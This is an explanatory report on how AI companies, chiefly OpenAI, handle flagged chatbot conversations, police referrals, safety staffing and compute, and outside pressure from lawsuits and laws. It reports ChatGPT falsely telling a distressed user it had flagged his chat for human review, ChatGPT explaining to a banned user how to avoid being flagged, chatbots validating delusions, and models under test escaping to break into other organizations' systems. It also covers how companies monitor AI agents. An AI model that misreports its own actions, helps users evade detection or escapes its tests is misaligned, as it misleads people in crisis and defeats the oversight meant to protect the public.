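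*Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* (2025) says it is unclear whether OpenAI was running such classifiers on conversations at the time. If it wasn't, there were no flags from them to act on. We also don't know how often the same classifiers would flag ordinary chats, since ChatGPT agreed with almost everybody that spring. Either way, OpenAI had a suitable tool but no procedure for using it.

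Brooks also contacted the company himself. He described the psychological harm and sent excerpts, so the company didn't have to detect the problem. He got automated messages before he reached a person, and according to Adler, the replies were mostly generic or irrelevant, such as advice on personalization settings. Support staff did not pass the case to the Trust & Safety team. Staffing may have contributed to this failure, and Adler recommends that companies staff their support teams appropriately. Training matters too, because an agent who doesn't recognize a delusion will give the wrong answer even with plenty of time.

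ChatGPT made things worse by repeatedly telling Brooks that it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it had no way of doing. The claims were convincing enough that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, asked the company whether they were true. A user who believes reviewers already have the case may stop looking for help elsewhere.

OpenAI replied that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the product responds to people in distress. The evidence on GPT-5 supports that, but improving the model doesn't address the failure of support staff to escalate.

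### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The victims were two of the shooter's relatives, at home, and five students and an educator at the secondary school. The shooter then died by suicide.

OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, eight months before the attack. Its software had flagged conversations about gun violence, and employees had read them. The Wall Street Journal later reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the account. Some thought it pointed to real violence and urged managers to alert the Canadian police, but the company decided not to.

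OpenAI said the account had not met its standard for referral to the police, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It said that referring people too readily can also cause harm.

*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that plaintiffs suing over the attack instead blame OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, which they claim overruled recommendations to call the police. OpenAI denies this. If the plaintiffs are right, people responsible for the company's reputation decided a question of public safety, whereas OpenAI's account would mean that staff applied a rule that was too strict. Messages from June 2025 could probably settle this if a court makes them public.

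Once a dozen employees had discussed the account, calling the police would have cost almost nothing, so neither explanation has much to do with the cost of review. The plaintiffs describe a different commercial motive, since people may write less freely to a chatbot if they know its maker reports users.

The decision looks easier in hindsight than it was. OpenAI has not said how many accounts it banned for violent content that summer, and if there were thousands, most of their owners presumably never attacked anyone. A referral might also have changed little. Canadian police had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. But officers who already knew the family could have made better use of a warning.

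The ban achieved very little because the shooter opened a second account. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) describes reporting by Mark Follman of Mother Jones magazine, who reviewed large parts of both accounts. Follman found that ChatGPT sometimes refused requests on the second account but had also explained how to avoid being flagged again. The shooter was still using ChatGPT on the day of the attack.

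Follman asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged the second account, and the company declined to answer. This is the most important gap in the case. If the systems never flagged the account, detection failed, and the chatbot itself may have contributed to the failure. Otherwise, either nobody read the flag or somebody read it and took no effective action.

OpenAI has since said that it is now better at detecting people who return after a ban, and that under its current rules it would refer the first account to the police. Particle News' *OpenAI faces new scrutiny over missed police alerts* reports that Sam Altman apologized publicly. It also reports that staff had urged the company to notify the police about violent conversations and that managers did not always do so, which suggests that Tumbler Ridge was not the only such dispute.

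### Rules that decide the budget

| Case | Did software notice? | Did a person read it? | What prevented a response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raine | Yes, according to the lawsuit | Apparently not | No procedure for self-harm flags |
| Brooks | A suitable classifier existed, but may not have been running | Support staff read his reports | Nobody escalated the case |
| Tumbler Ridge, first account | Yes | Yes | The referral standard, or the managers who applied it |
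| Tumbler Ridge, second account | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

A shortage of reviewers is not the main documented cause in any of these cases. That counts against the simplest version of the critics' argument, that people are harmed because a company won't pay for enough reviewers.

But rules and staffing are hard to separate, because the rules determine how many staff a company needs. If OpenAI had decided in 2024 that a person should read every conversation with signs of suicidal planning, it would have needed thousands of reviewers. Because it didn't require this, it could have a very small team with no backlog of self-harm cases. No published document shows that cost was the reason for the rule. OpenAI cited privacy as its reason for not reporting such cases to the police, but that is a separate decision from whether its own staff should read them.

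### How large the review team is

In August 2025 OpenAI called its reviewers "a small team". Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search through millions of messages and cannot keep up. Sarah, who used to do this work, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. The article's insider account is the most direct evidence of a staffing failure.

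A rough calculation shows how much a "small" or "tiny" team could review. At five minutes per conversation, a full-time reviewer gets through about 480 a week. A team of 50 would read 24,000, enough for one conversation each from 2% of the 1.2 million people a week who, by OpenAI's estimate in October 2025, showed signs of suicidal planning. Even 500 reviewers would reach only a fifth of them. A small team therefore can't be reading most of these cases unless software has already narrowed them down a great deal.

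According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), reviewers read flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behavior over time. In a limited number of cases, staff investigate further and rate the risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioral experts on the difficult ones.

This is a sensible design, and reading for patterns over time addresses a weakness that mattered for both Raine and Brooks. But the post doesn't give the number of reviewers or a target for how quickly they should read a flag. At an OpenAI forum in July 2026, a leader of the company's intelligence and investigations team called it "a very downstream team in our safety stack". Such a team works on problems that earlier safeguards let through, so its workload depends on how well those safeguards perform.

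A member of the wellbeing council that advises OpenAI told The Observer that the council did not know how the company had estimated that 560,000 users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI had not disclosed how it defines chatbot-related delusions or how it detects them in conversations.

### Reports that users send in

User reports should be the easiest warnings to act on, because someone has already identified the worrying passage and explained what is wrong. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested how OpenAI handles them. In September 2025, its researchers opened an account as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and had two conversations with ChatGPT, one about self-harm and suicide and the other about eating disorders. They reported each of the 20 most harmful replies through OpenAI's web form for users in the European Union.

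CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* says that the account received only one answer in two weeks, seven days after the reports were submitted. The answer did not specify which report it concerned, address the harmful replies or offer any next step.

CCDH could see only the emails it received, so its test measured whether OpenAI answered, not whether anyone read the reports. Staff may have treated 20 reports from one account as one case, which would make a single reply less surprising. The flagged chatbot responses may have gone into training data or a list of known failures without anyone telling the user. But a child in real distress would have waited a week for an email that didn't help, which is a failure even if an engineer was already working on the problem.

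The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to acknowledge reports and tell the people who submitted them what they decided. It is less clear whether a private chat with ChatGPT counts as hosted content. If it doesn't, these rules don't require the company to respond to reports sent through its reporting form, and it could assign fewer staff to them.

### What changed in 2026

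The most important change was to when OpenAI refers users to the police. It still requires an imminent and credible risk to others, but a reviewer can now refer a case based on its overall pattern, because a dangerous user may never spell out a target, a weapon and a time. When OpenAI bans someone for violence, it may also ban that person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Both changes closely match what went wrong before Tumbler Ridge.

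OpenAI has also tried to address danger that builds up across several conversations, using notes that carry warning signs into later chats. It reports that in more than 4,000 evaluations, these notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat an ordinary user as dangerous for weeks, and the user may not know why.

Another group's work gives some support to the Youth AI Safety Institute's finding that alerts to parents often fail. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) describes a second investigation by the group that tested user reports. Researchers again posed as children, and in almost all cases where a child appeared to be in crisis, no alert went to the parents.

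Both groups used invented teenagers and campaign for stricter rules, so their tests are not independent measurements of how the alerts work in real families. Still, it is hard to see why a conversation that frightened both groups' testers did not trigger an alert to a parent. The software may not have flagged it, reviewers may have dismissed it, or the threshold may be very high. OpenAI could find out from its logs within a day.

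On October 30, OpenAI announced further measures. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and teenagers less practical information about weapons. It will also be able to end a conversation when a user keeps returning to the idea of hurting someone. Ending a chat reduces usage somewhat and doesn't require a reviewer, but it doesn't alert anyone else to the danger.

### Why 200 police referrals are hard to interpret

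In its October announcement, OpenAI also gave the first figure for how often it contacts the authorities. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not give figures for earlier quarters, the countries involved, the outcomes, or the number of conversations the cases came from. Two hundred referrals in a quarter is about 15 a week, or one a week for every 80 million weekly users.

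Whether that total is high depends on how many users revealed real plans and how many referrals were correct. These invented examples show how the same total could arise in very different situations.

| Users whose chats revealed real plans | Correct referrals | Mistaken referrals | Share of plans reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 4,000 | 160 | 40 | 4% |
| 4,000 | 20 | 180 | 0.5% |

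In the first scenario, OpenAI would have an excellent record. In the last, it would be missing nearly everyone who was dangerous and sending the police to 180 people who were not dangerous.

Homicide rates give a crude estimate of how many cases there might be. Roughly five people in 100,000 worldwide die by homicide each year. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users killed at about that rate, they would kill some 15,000 people a quarter. Most killers don't tell a chatbot their plans, but if 1% did, that would be 150 cases, and 200 referrals could cover most of them. At 10%, the referrals would cover at most about an eighth. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which percentage is closer, and the company may not know either.

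A rising count would be just as hard to interpret. The count could rise because danger increased, detection improved, or the company adopted a looser standard like the one OpenAI described in April. It could fall because the chatbot was calming people down or because reviewers were overwhelmed.

OpenAI says the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports. One concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of planning to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and the man spent 54 days in custody. After his release on August 13, he had to wear a court-ordered bracelet and was banned from approaching his son. That means he was in custody by about June 20, so this referral probably isn't one of the 200 from July to September.

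The man denies guilt, and his lawyer says OpenAI handed over only what he wrote, without ChatGPT's replies. Missing replies can change how a conversation reads, particularly if the chatbot encouraged the user or supplied the story he was continuing. The referral may have saved a child's life, or a mistake may have deprived the man of nearly two months of freedom and contact with his son.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027 with a report on the second half of 2026. The reports will describe how the company detects and handles violence, with anonymized examples and "relevant data". Rijo points out that the company has not committed to any particular metric. Referral counts would be much more informative if OpenAI also published the number of flags, the share that people read, the typical delay, and what the police concluded about each case. The most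 useful figures would be how many people charged with serious violence had used ChatGPT and how many of those OpenAI had flagged beforehand, because, unlike referral counts, they would show how many cases the company missed.

### Other companies

In early 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, sued Google over his son's death, alleging that Gemini had drawn his son into a delusional world and coached him through suicide. He also alleges that no self-harm detection was triggered and that nobody at Google intervened. Google says Gemini referred Gavalas to a crisis line many times. As in the Raine case, both claims could be true if the model recognized the danger but the company had no further step to take.

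Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at the City University of New York, tested how well models recognize such danger. According to the Pulitzer Center, Nicholls gave five chatbots a conversation with a simulated user who became steadily more delusional. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 responded more safely as the conversation went on, because they had more evidence that something was wrong. GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 validated the delusions, and Grok often treated disturbing messages as role play without checking. Newer models have since replaced all five, and Nicholls thinks the new Gemini is safer. OpenAI had warned in 2025 that its safeguards grew weaker as chats got longer, but the two safer models show that by early 2026 a long conversation could make danger easier to detect.

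At Character.AI, the closest equivalent to the CCDH test is the email that a user sent to the help center and Kentucky later obtained. It is not known whether anyone acted on it. The company now has so few employees left that they would struggle to answer many such emails.

Meta announced in February 2026 that it was building alerts for parents whose teenagers try to discuss suicide or self-harm with its AI. This is close to OpenAI's approach and will also depend on where the company sets the threshold and how quickly it sends an alert. Anthropic announced a different response in December 2025. When a classifier detects signs of suicidal thoughts in a conversation with Claude, a panel with crisis lines appears on the screen. The panel appears immediately, doesn't expose the conversation to a stranger and costs very little per conversation. But the person in crisis still has to decide to call,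 and Adam Raine had received that kind of advice more than 100 times by OpenAI's count.

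## Safety staff, computing power and warnings from employees

A company's safety budget should be better evidence of how much it would give up to protect its users than a panel of crisis lines, which costs almost nothing to show. If safety has a high priority, the company should have many people working on it and give them plenty of computing power, and managers should listen when they say a release is premature. But companies publish very little about safety staff and computing power, and much of what outsiders know about ignored warnings comes from leaks and former employees.

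### What companies disclose

OpenAI's accounts for 2025 have a line for sales and marketing, but companies usually include safety researchers' salaries in a much larger total for research. Overall headcounts are also little help in measuring safety staffing. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) puts Anthropic's staff at more than 5,000, including salespeople as well as safety researchers.

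Even a company that wanted to publish a safety budget would have trouble deciding what to include in it. An engineer who teaches a chatbot to admit when it doesn't know something makes it both safer and easier to sell. The company could count her salary as safety spending, count it as product development or split it between the two.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives more detail about who can decide to spend money on safety. According to the filing, the company has a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the directors, and the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. These arrangements make it easier for managers to spend money that shareholders would rather keep, but the duty to balance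 interests sets no minimum for safety spending. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how they divide their computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

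Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. If half of that went to research and development (a guess) and the July week was typical, safety work used about $300 million of computing that quarter, or a little under 2% of Anthropic's revenue. The $300 million leaves out salaries and any safety checks on customers' conversations that Anthropic doesn't count as research.

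A low share of computing power doesn't necessarily mean little safety work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the estimate, includes Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a leading model. For example, three people could spend a month interviewing distressed users and use hardly any. The share would also fall if Anthropic doubled its training runs and left its safety work unchanged.

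The same report gives figures on how Anthropic oversees the AI agents that work on its own systems. Software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and human reviewers get the 50 or so with the highest priority. Even at an hour each, reading those would take one or two people a week. Anthropic therefore relies almost entirely on AI to decide which warnings people should review, which may work well if the ranking is good. The figures cover only these internal agents, so they don't show how many people read customers' chats.

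Outside experts can see more than the public, but companies limit what those experts can disclose. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. Rivals could also learn from a detailed safety budget, so a company that wants to keep its budget private has a commercial reason to do so, in addition to avoiding embarrassment.

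### What the ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best-known attempt to compare companies on safety. In July, a panel of experts graded nine companies for the institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta came fourth, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists the top three scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, on a scale where an A is 4.

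The highest grade was B+ for sharing information and B- for current harms, the subject closest to the problems of chatbot users. On existential safety, which concerns AI powerful enough to threaten humanity, no company did better than D+ and six of the nine failed.

The index is a poor guide to how much a company spends on safety. It grades practices such as risk assessment, governance and transparency, and a company could improve some of its grades by publishing a better policy without hiring anyone to carry it out. eWeek also cautions that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model behaves. Still, critics can check whether companies keep their written promises. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to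 pause development.

### OpenAI's pledge of a fifth

In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team and promised it 20% of the company's existing computing resources, according to Fortune (2024). The team had four years to find ways of controlling AI far more intelligent than people. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led it.

Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever. He wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Five people familiar with the team's work supported his account to Fortune (2024), which reported that OpenAI never fulfilled the pledge.

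According to Tech Brew's summary, a New Yorker investigation from April 2026 put the team's actual share of computing power at around 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the investigation drew on memos by Sutskever and notes by Dario Amodei, who both went on to found their own AI companies. That gives them a motive to criticize OpenAI, and Leike now works for Amodei's company, Anthropic. But Amodei left OpenAI before it made the pledge, so his notes can't be the source of the figure, and Leike made his complaint the week he resigned.

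OpenAI responded in 2024 that it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research division. Altman told the New Yorker that his "vibes" didn't match much of traditional AI safety, but that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". Neither OpenAI nor Altman disputed the 1–2% figure in these responses.

The size of the shortfall depends on how one reads the promise. In the table, a company's computing power triples every year, which is about the same as You's estimate of how fast OpenAI's spending on computing power has grown.

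| What the company promises the team | At the start | After one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fifth of whatever it has at the time | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A fixed amount, a fifth of what it had at the start | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% |
| One year's use of that fixed amount, spread over four years | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% |

The word "existing" rules out the first reading. Under the second reading, the team should still have had about 8% when it ended after ten months, at least four times what the New Yorker reported. The 2% would have been enough only under the third reading, and only near the end. OpenAI could also have planned to deliver most of the computing power in the fourth year, but it dissolved the team in the first year.

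If the team's chips were slower than the company's other chips, its share of computing power was smaller than its share of chips. For example, if it had 2% of the chips and each did a third as much work as the others, it would have had only about 0.7% of the computing power. But counting only that team's chips leaves out safety work by other teams at OpenAI. We can't conclude from the two percentages that Anthropic spends several times as much on safety as OpenAI did, because Anthropic's 6% covers safety work generally, and only as a share of research computing. If research used half of Anthropic's computing power, the same work would be 3% of the total.

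None of these readings explains why people who worked on the project said they couldn't get the computing power they needed. High prices and competing products are one explanation. Internal politics may be another, since Fortune's sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and Altman returned within days.

### Who gives up the computing power

A company that wants more computing power for safety can take it from customers or from the research that makes models more capable. Customers may then get slower answers or tighter usage limits, which can reduce use, while cutting research computing power delays the next model.

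Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models where a regulator should find computing power for safety research if it wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe while limiting what customers lose. The answer depends on how much better the service will be once the most advanced models are finished. If it will be much better, customers lose more from a delay, so the computing power should come from what is used to serve them now. If the improvement is smaller, some should come from capability research as well.

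In Gan's main example, the world has a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. Moving computing power from customers to safety early cuts this to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research. These numbers are not forecasts, because they depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured. But the model suggests that society may give up the least by doing safety work with computing power that now serves users, which a company trying to increase daily use would be very reluctant to cut.

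Someone would have to check whether companies followed a rule that set a minimum share of computing power for safety. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job on their chips, recording who ran it, which model it used, what it was for and how many hours it took. They concede that companies could cheat a simple version by relabeling ordinary research. They think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If the same error applied to safety work, it could be as large as all the safety work Anthropic reported for July.

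### Splitting up the safety teams

OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team in May 2024 and later dissolved a team that worked on readiness for human-level AI. WIRED reported in November 2025 that Andrea Vallone, who led research on how ChatGPT should respond to distressed users, would leave at the end of that year. Her work dealt much more directly with the harms of everyday chatbot use than superalignment did. People change jobs for many reasons, so her departure alone doesn't show that OpenAI cared less about the problem.

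The preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) says, citing the Financial Times, that the company disbanded the team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams took over separate areas such as biological and cyber risk, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team for about five months, moved to work on AI that improves itself.

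OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. It told The Next Web that each area has research leaders, who all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The two accounts give largely the same description of who does the work, but differ on whether those people are a team.

There is a good case for having safety staff work beside engineers instead of in a separate team. A central team can become a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on", as The Next Web puts it. A biologist working beside the engineers might spot a flaw and get it fixed within days, while a separate team might not see the model until it was nearly finished. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes also saw possible advantages in the 2024 reorganization, though he thought critics had good reason to be skeptical.

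The main risk, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, is that if the biologist's manager gets a bonus for releasing models on time, the biologist will come under pressure to put the schedule first. Having her report to a head of safety would reduce the pressure, as long as that person sets her pay and can stop a release. OpenAI says its risk leaders report to Jain. Evidence that Jain has blocked a launch that product managers wanted would be more reassuring.

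OpenAI reorganized the team weeks after a serious security failure and ahead of its planned stock market listing, and called the change streamlining. The timing looks bad, but in August the company slowed work on its next model because of the danger the model posed. Either the reorganization left enough authority in place to do this, or the danger was so obvious that people would have noticed it under any structure.

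### Warnings about the release schedule

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which two employees told top executives they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the company could release the models on time. Months later, models under test escaped and broke into other organizations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software.

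The emails, like the written objections at Meta, are strong evidence that employees saw the risk in advance. They are weaker evidence that executives were generally careless, since we don't know how many similar warnings OpenAI acted on. We also don't know whether the monitoring these employees wanted would have caught the escape.

This dispute was about the speed of releases, and nobody claims that the executives were trying to make users chat for longer. It is still relevant because a late release can lose users to a rival, and because the two problems look similar to a manager. A launch date is definite and everyone can see when the company misses it, while the harm from inadequate monitoring is only a possibility until it happens. The testers who thought the April 2025 version of ChatGPT felt wrong were at the same disadvantage against a favorable A/B test.

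Another warning related more directly to engagement. In February 2026, KFGO reported that a researcher had quit OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she thought created "a potential for manipulating users". She took the danger seriously enough to resign, but she was warning that manipulation could happen, not reporting that it had. The same week, news came out that Ryan Beiermeister, who had opposed the plan for erotica, had been dismissed.

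Anthropic has lost people over safety too. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September 2026, and in November joined more than 100 protesters outside its offices on the day its shares began trading. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Anthropic replied that it remains true to its vision and wants companies to compete on safety. Coxon objected to the development of ever more powerful AI, so his case is little evidence of how Anthropic treats people who use Claude.

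### The three dismissals

At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine it independently.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company insisted the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no specifics and did not link the firings to METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

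The three answered in an open letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in separate posts. Each had a different story:

| Employee | Their account of what happened |
| --- | --- |
| Korbak | OpenAI told him orally that it fired him over how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job |
| Wang | She accidentally opened a sensitive email through access to an executive's account that she had asked IT to remove, and reported it within minutes |
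| Balesni | He shared material with people at other companies for a joint safety project, with senior support and after removing sensitive details |

The letter concedes that Wang opened an email she shouldn't have seen and that the other two exchanged information with outsiders. The disagreement is over whether the rules allowed this. The letter also says that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation "in real time". That makes both an honest mistake and a sincere disagreement between the company and its staff about the limits more likely. OpenAI could help outsiders judge by publishing the rules as they stood in September, without revealing anything about the three people.

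Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, but the public evidence doesn't establish this. Companies have legitimate reasons to protect information, and working on safety doesn't make every disclosure acceptable. However, OpenAI's explanation is too general for employees to tell what they must avoid.

That uncertainty can do damage even if the firings were justified. Suppose ten employees notice a flaw and each has a 30% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, there is a 97% chance that at least one will report it. If fear reduces each person's chance to 5%, that falls to 40%. Managers might then take the drop in complaints as a sign that the product had become safer.

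The letter says that current employees are now afraid to speak, but its writers no longer work at OpenAI and are defending their own conduct. Before the firings, OpenAI employees dissented fairly openly, and 394 had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". If far fewer sign the next one, that would support the letter's claim. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, to give outside assessors the access it promised, and not to build models that are harder to monitor.

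### When companies did slow down

OpenAI has also accepted delays and costs for safety. In July 2026 it described an internal model, designed to work alone for long periods, that behaved in ways the company's usual tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests, improved the safeguards and then restored access. The pause disrupted relatively little, since the model was in limited internal use and no customers were waiting for it.

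Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that in August OpenAI stopped one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. The reasons included the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's inability to rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cyber risk.

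OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and the company said it would not bill customers for this. OpenAI has not said how much of its computing the system covers. If it covered a quarter, it would add 5% to the total computing cost, several times the share that the superalignment team reportedly got. Still, OpenAI is spending a substantial amount on human oversight while under pressure to increase revenue.

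The spending followed an attack that had embarrassed OpenAI and drawn governments' attention. In the first economic model, the company could now expect to pay a much larger share of the cost of the next such failure, so its best level of safety spending rose. The new monitoring covers what AI models do during research. It doesn't provide staff to read a suicidal user's messages, and a company could be very careful about one of these dangers while neglecting the other.

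Anthropic said in August that it had no need to slow down. But concern about unreleased models has spread at both companies, according to an Axios report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates said many employees no longer believe their company's most capable models can be released safely. Some want to keep such models for internal use, while others question whether to train new ones at all. Anthropic's chief executive has called for a coordinated slowdown, but Mowshowitz interprets the stock offering documents to mean that the company won't slow down unless its rivals do.

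## What companies changed under lawsuits, laws and public pressure

A company that won't slow down unless its rivals do may still change its product when courts, legislators or investors make carelessness expensive. Chatbot companies introduced most of their user protections between late 2024 and late 2026, usually soon after a lawsuit, a news report or a death. This suggests that outside pressure prompted these changes, though timing alone is weaker evidence of that than it may seem.

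### Twelve measures and what came before them

The table pairs each measure with the most obvious event in the months before it. "None" means the company adopted the measure before it had any user-safety scandal of its own.

| Date | Measure | Event before it | Time between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Anthropic: Claude for adults only | None | – |
| December 12, 2024 | Character.AI: separate model for teenagers, reminder after an hour of chat | Second lawsuit by families, December 9 | 3 days |
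| August 4, 2025 | OpenAI: break reminders | Withdrawal of the flattering update, late April | 14 weeks |
| September 29, 2025 | OpenAI: parental controls, with alerts about self-harm | Raine lawsuit, August 26 | 5 weeks |
| October 17, 2025 | Meta: announces that parents will be able to turn off AI characters | Reuters report on its chatbot rules, August 14 | 9 weeks |
| October 29, 2025 | Character.AI: announces end of open-ended chat for minors | Senators announce a bill, October 28 | 1 day |
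| December 2025 | Anthropic: panel with crisis lines | None | – |
| January 2026 | OpenAI: age prediction | Raine lawsuit, August 2025 | 5 months |
| January 2026 | Meta: no AI characters for teenagers | Reuters report, August 2025 | 5 months |
| By April 2026 | OpenAI: looser standard for police referrals | Tumbler Ridge shooting, February 10 | Under 12 weeks |
| August 18, 2026 | OpenAI: ChatGPT for Teens | Florida's lawsuit, June | 7–11 weeks |
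| October 30, 2026 | OpenAI: less detail about past attacks, power to end some chats | Eight states sue, October 14 | 16 days |

Some of these measures came too soon after the event to have been caused by it. Character.AI can't have built a separate model for teenagers in the three days after the December suit, so it must have started earlier, perhaps after Megan Garcia sued in October. The gap also depends on which event one counts from. Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for minors came a day after the senators' announcement, but a year after Garcia's suit.

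Lawsuits, hearings and exposés were also so frequent that a safety release could closely follow one by chance. If they arrived at random, one every six weeks on average, a company that ignored them all and released a safety feature on an arbitrary date would still have a 57% chance of releasing it within five weeks after the latest one.

The evidence that outside pressure caused a change is stronger when the company had earlier refused to make it. Meta's leaders reportedly turned down parental controls for chatbots in early 2024, when staff pushed for them, and the company announced them nine weeks after the Reuters report. OpenAI's new rules on police referrals and repeat accounts closely match what went wrong before Tumbler Ridge. Outside pressure explains both changes much better than coincidence does.

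Anthropic's two measures show that a company can act before it has a scandal of its own, although by December 2025 Anthropic had seen OpenAI face several lawsuits. Both measures also cost Anthropic fairly little money, because it sells mainly to businesses. OpenAI introduced its break reminders three weeks before the Raine suit, so the suit can't have caused them.

### How many lawsuits there are

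In November 2025, ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that tracks AI lawsuits, counted 13 product liability suits against AI companies, eight against OpenAI and five against Character.AI and Google. In February 2026, a San Francisco court assigned about a dozen of the OpenAI cases to one judge for pretrial proceedings. By July there were about two dozen, and *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. The coordinated group had grown to 33 cases by December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*.

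That total leaves out federal cases, including the first seven from Tumbler Ridge families, which Michigan Public (2026) reported in April. It also leaves out lawsuits by governments. Florida sued OpenAI in June, British Columbia in September, eight more US states on October 14 and California on November 16.

The number of suits is a poor measure of how often chatbots hurt people. Many people who are harmed never sue, while many law firms now advertise for clients in AI suicide cases, according to AEI, a think tank. The eight October suits are not independent investigations, because the states share outside lawyers and their complaints contain large identical passages, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

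### What the plaintiffs argue

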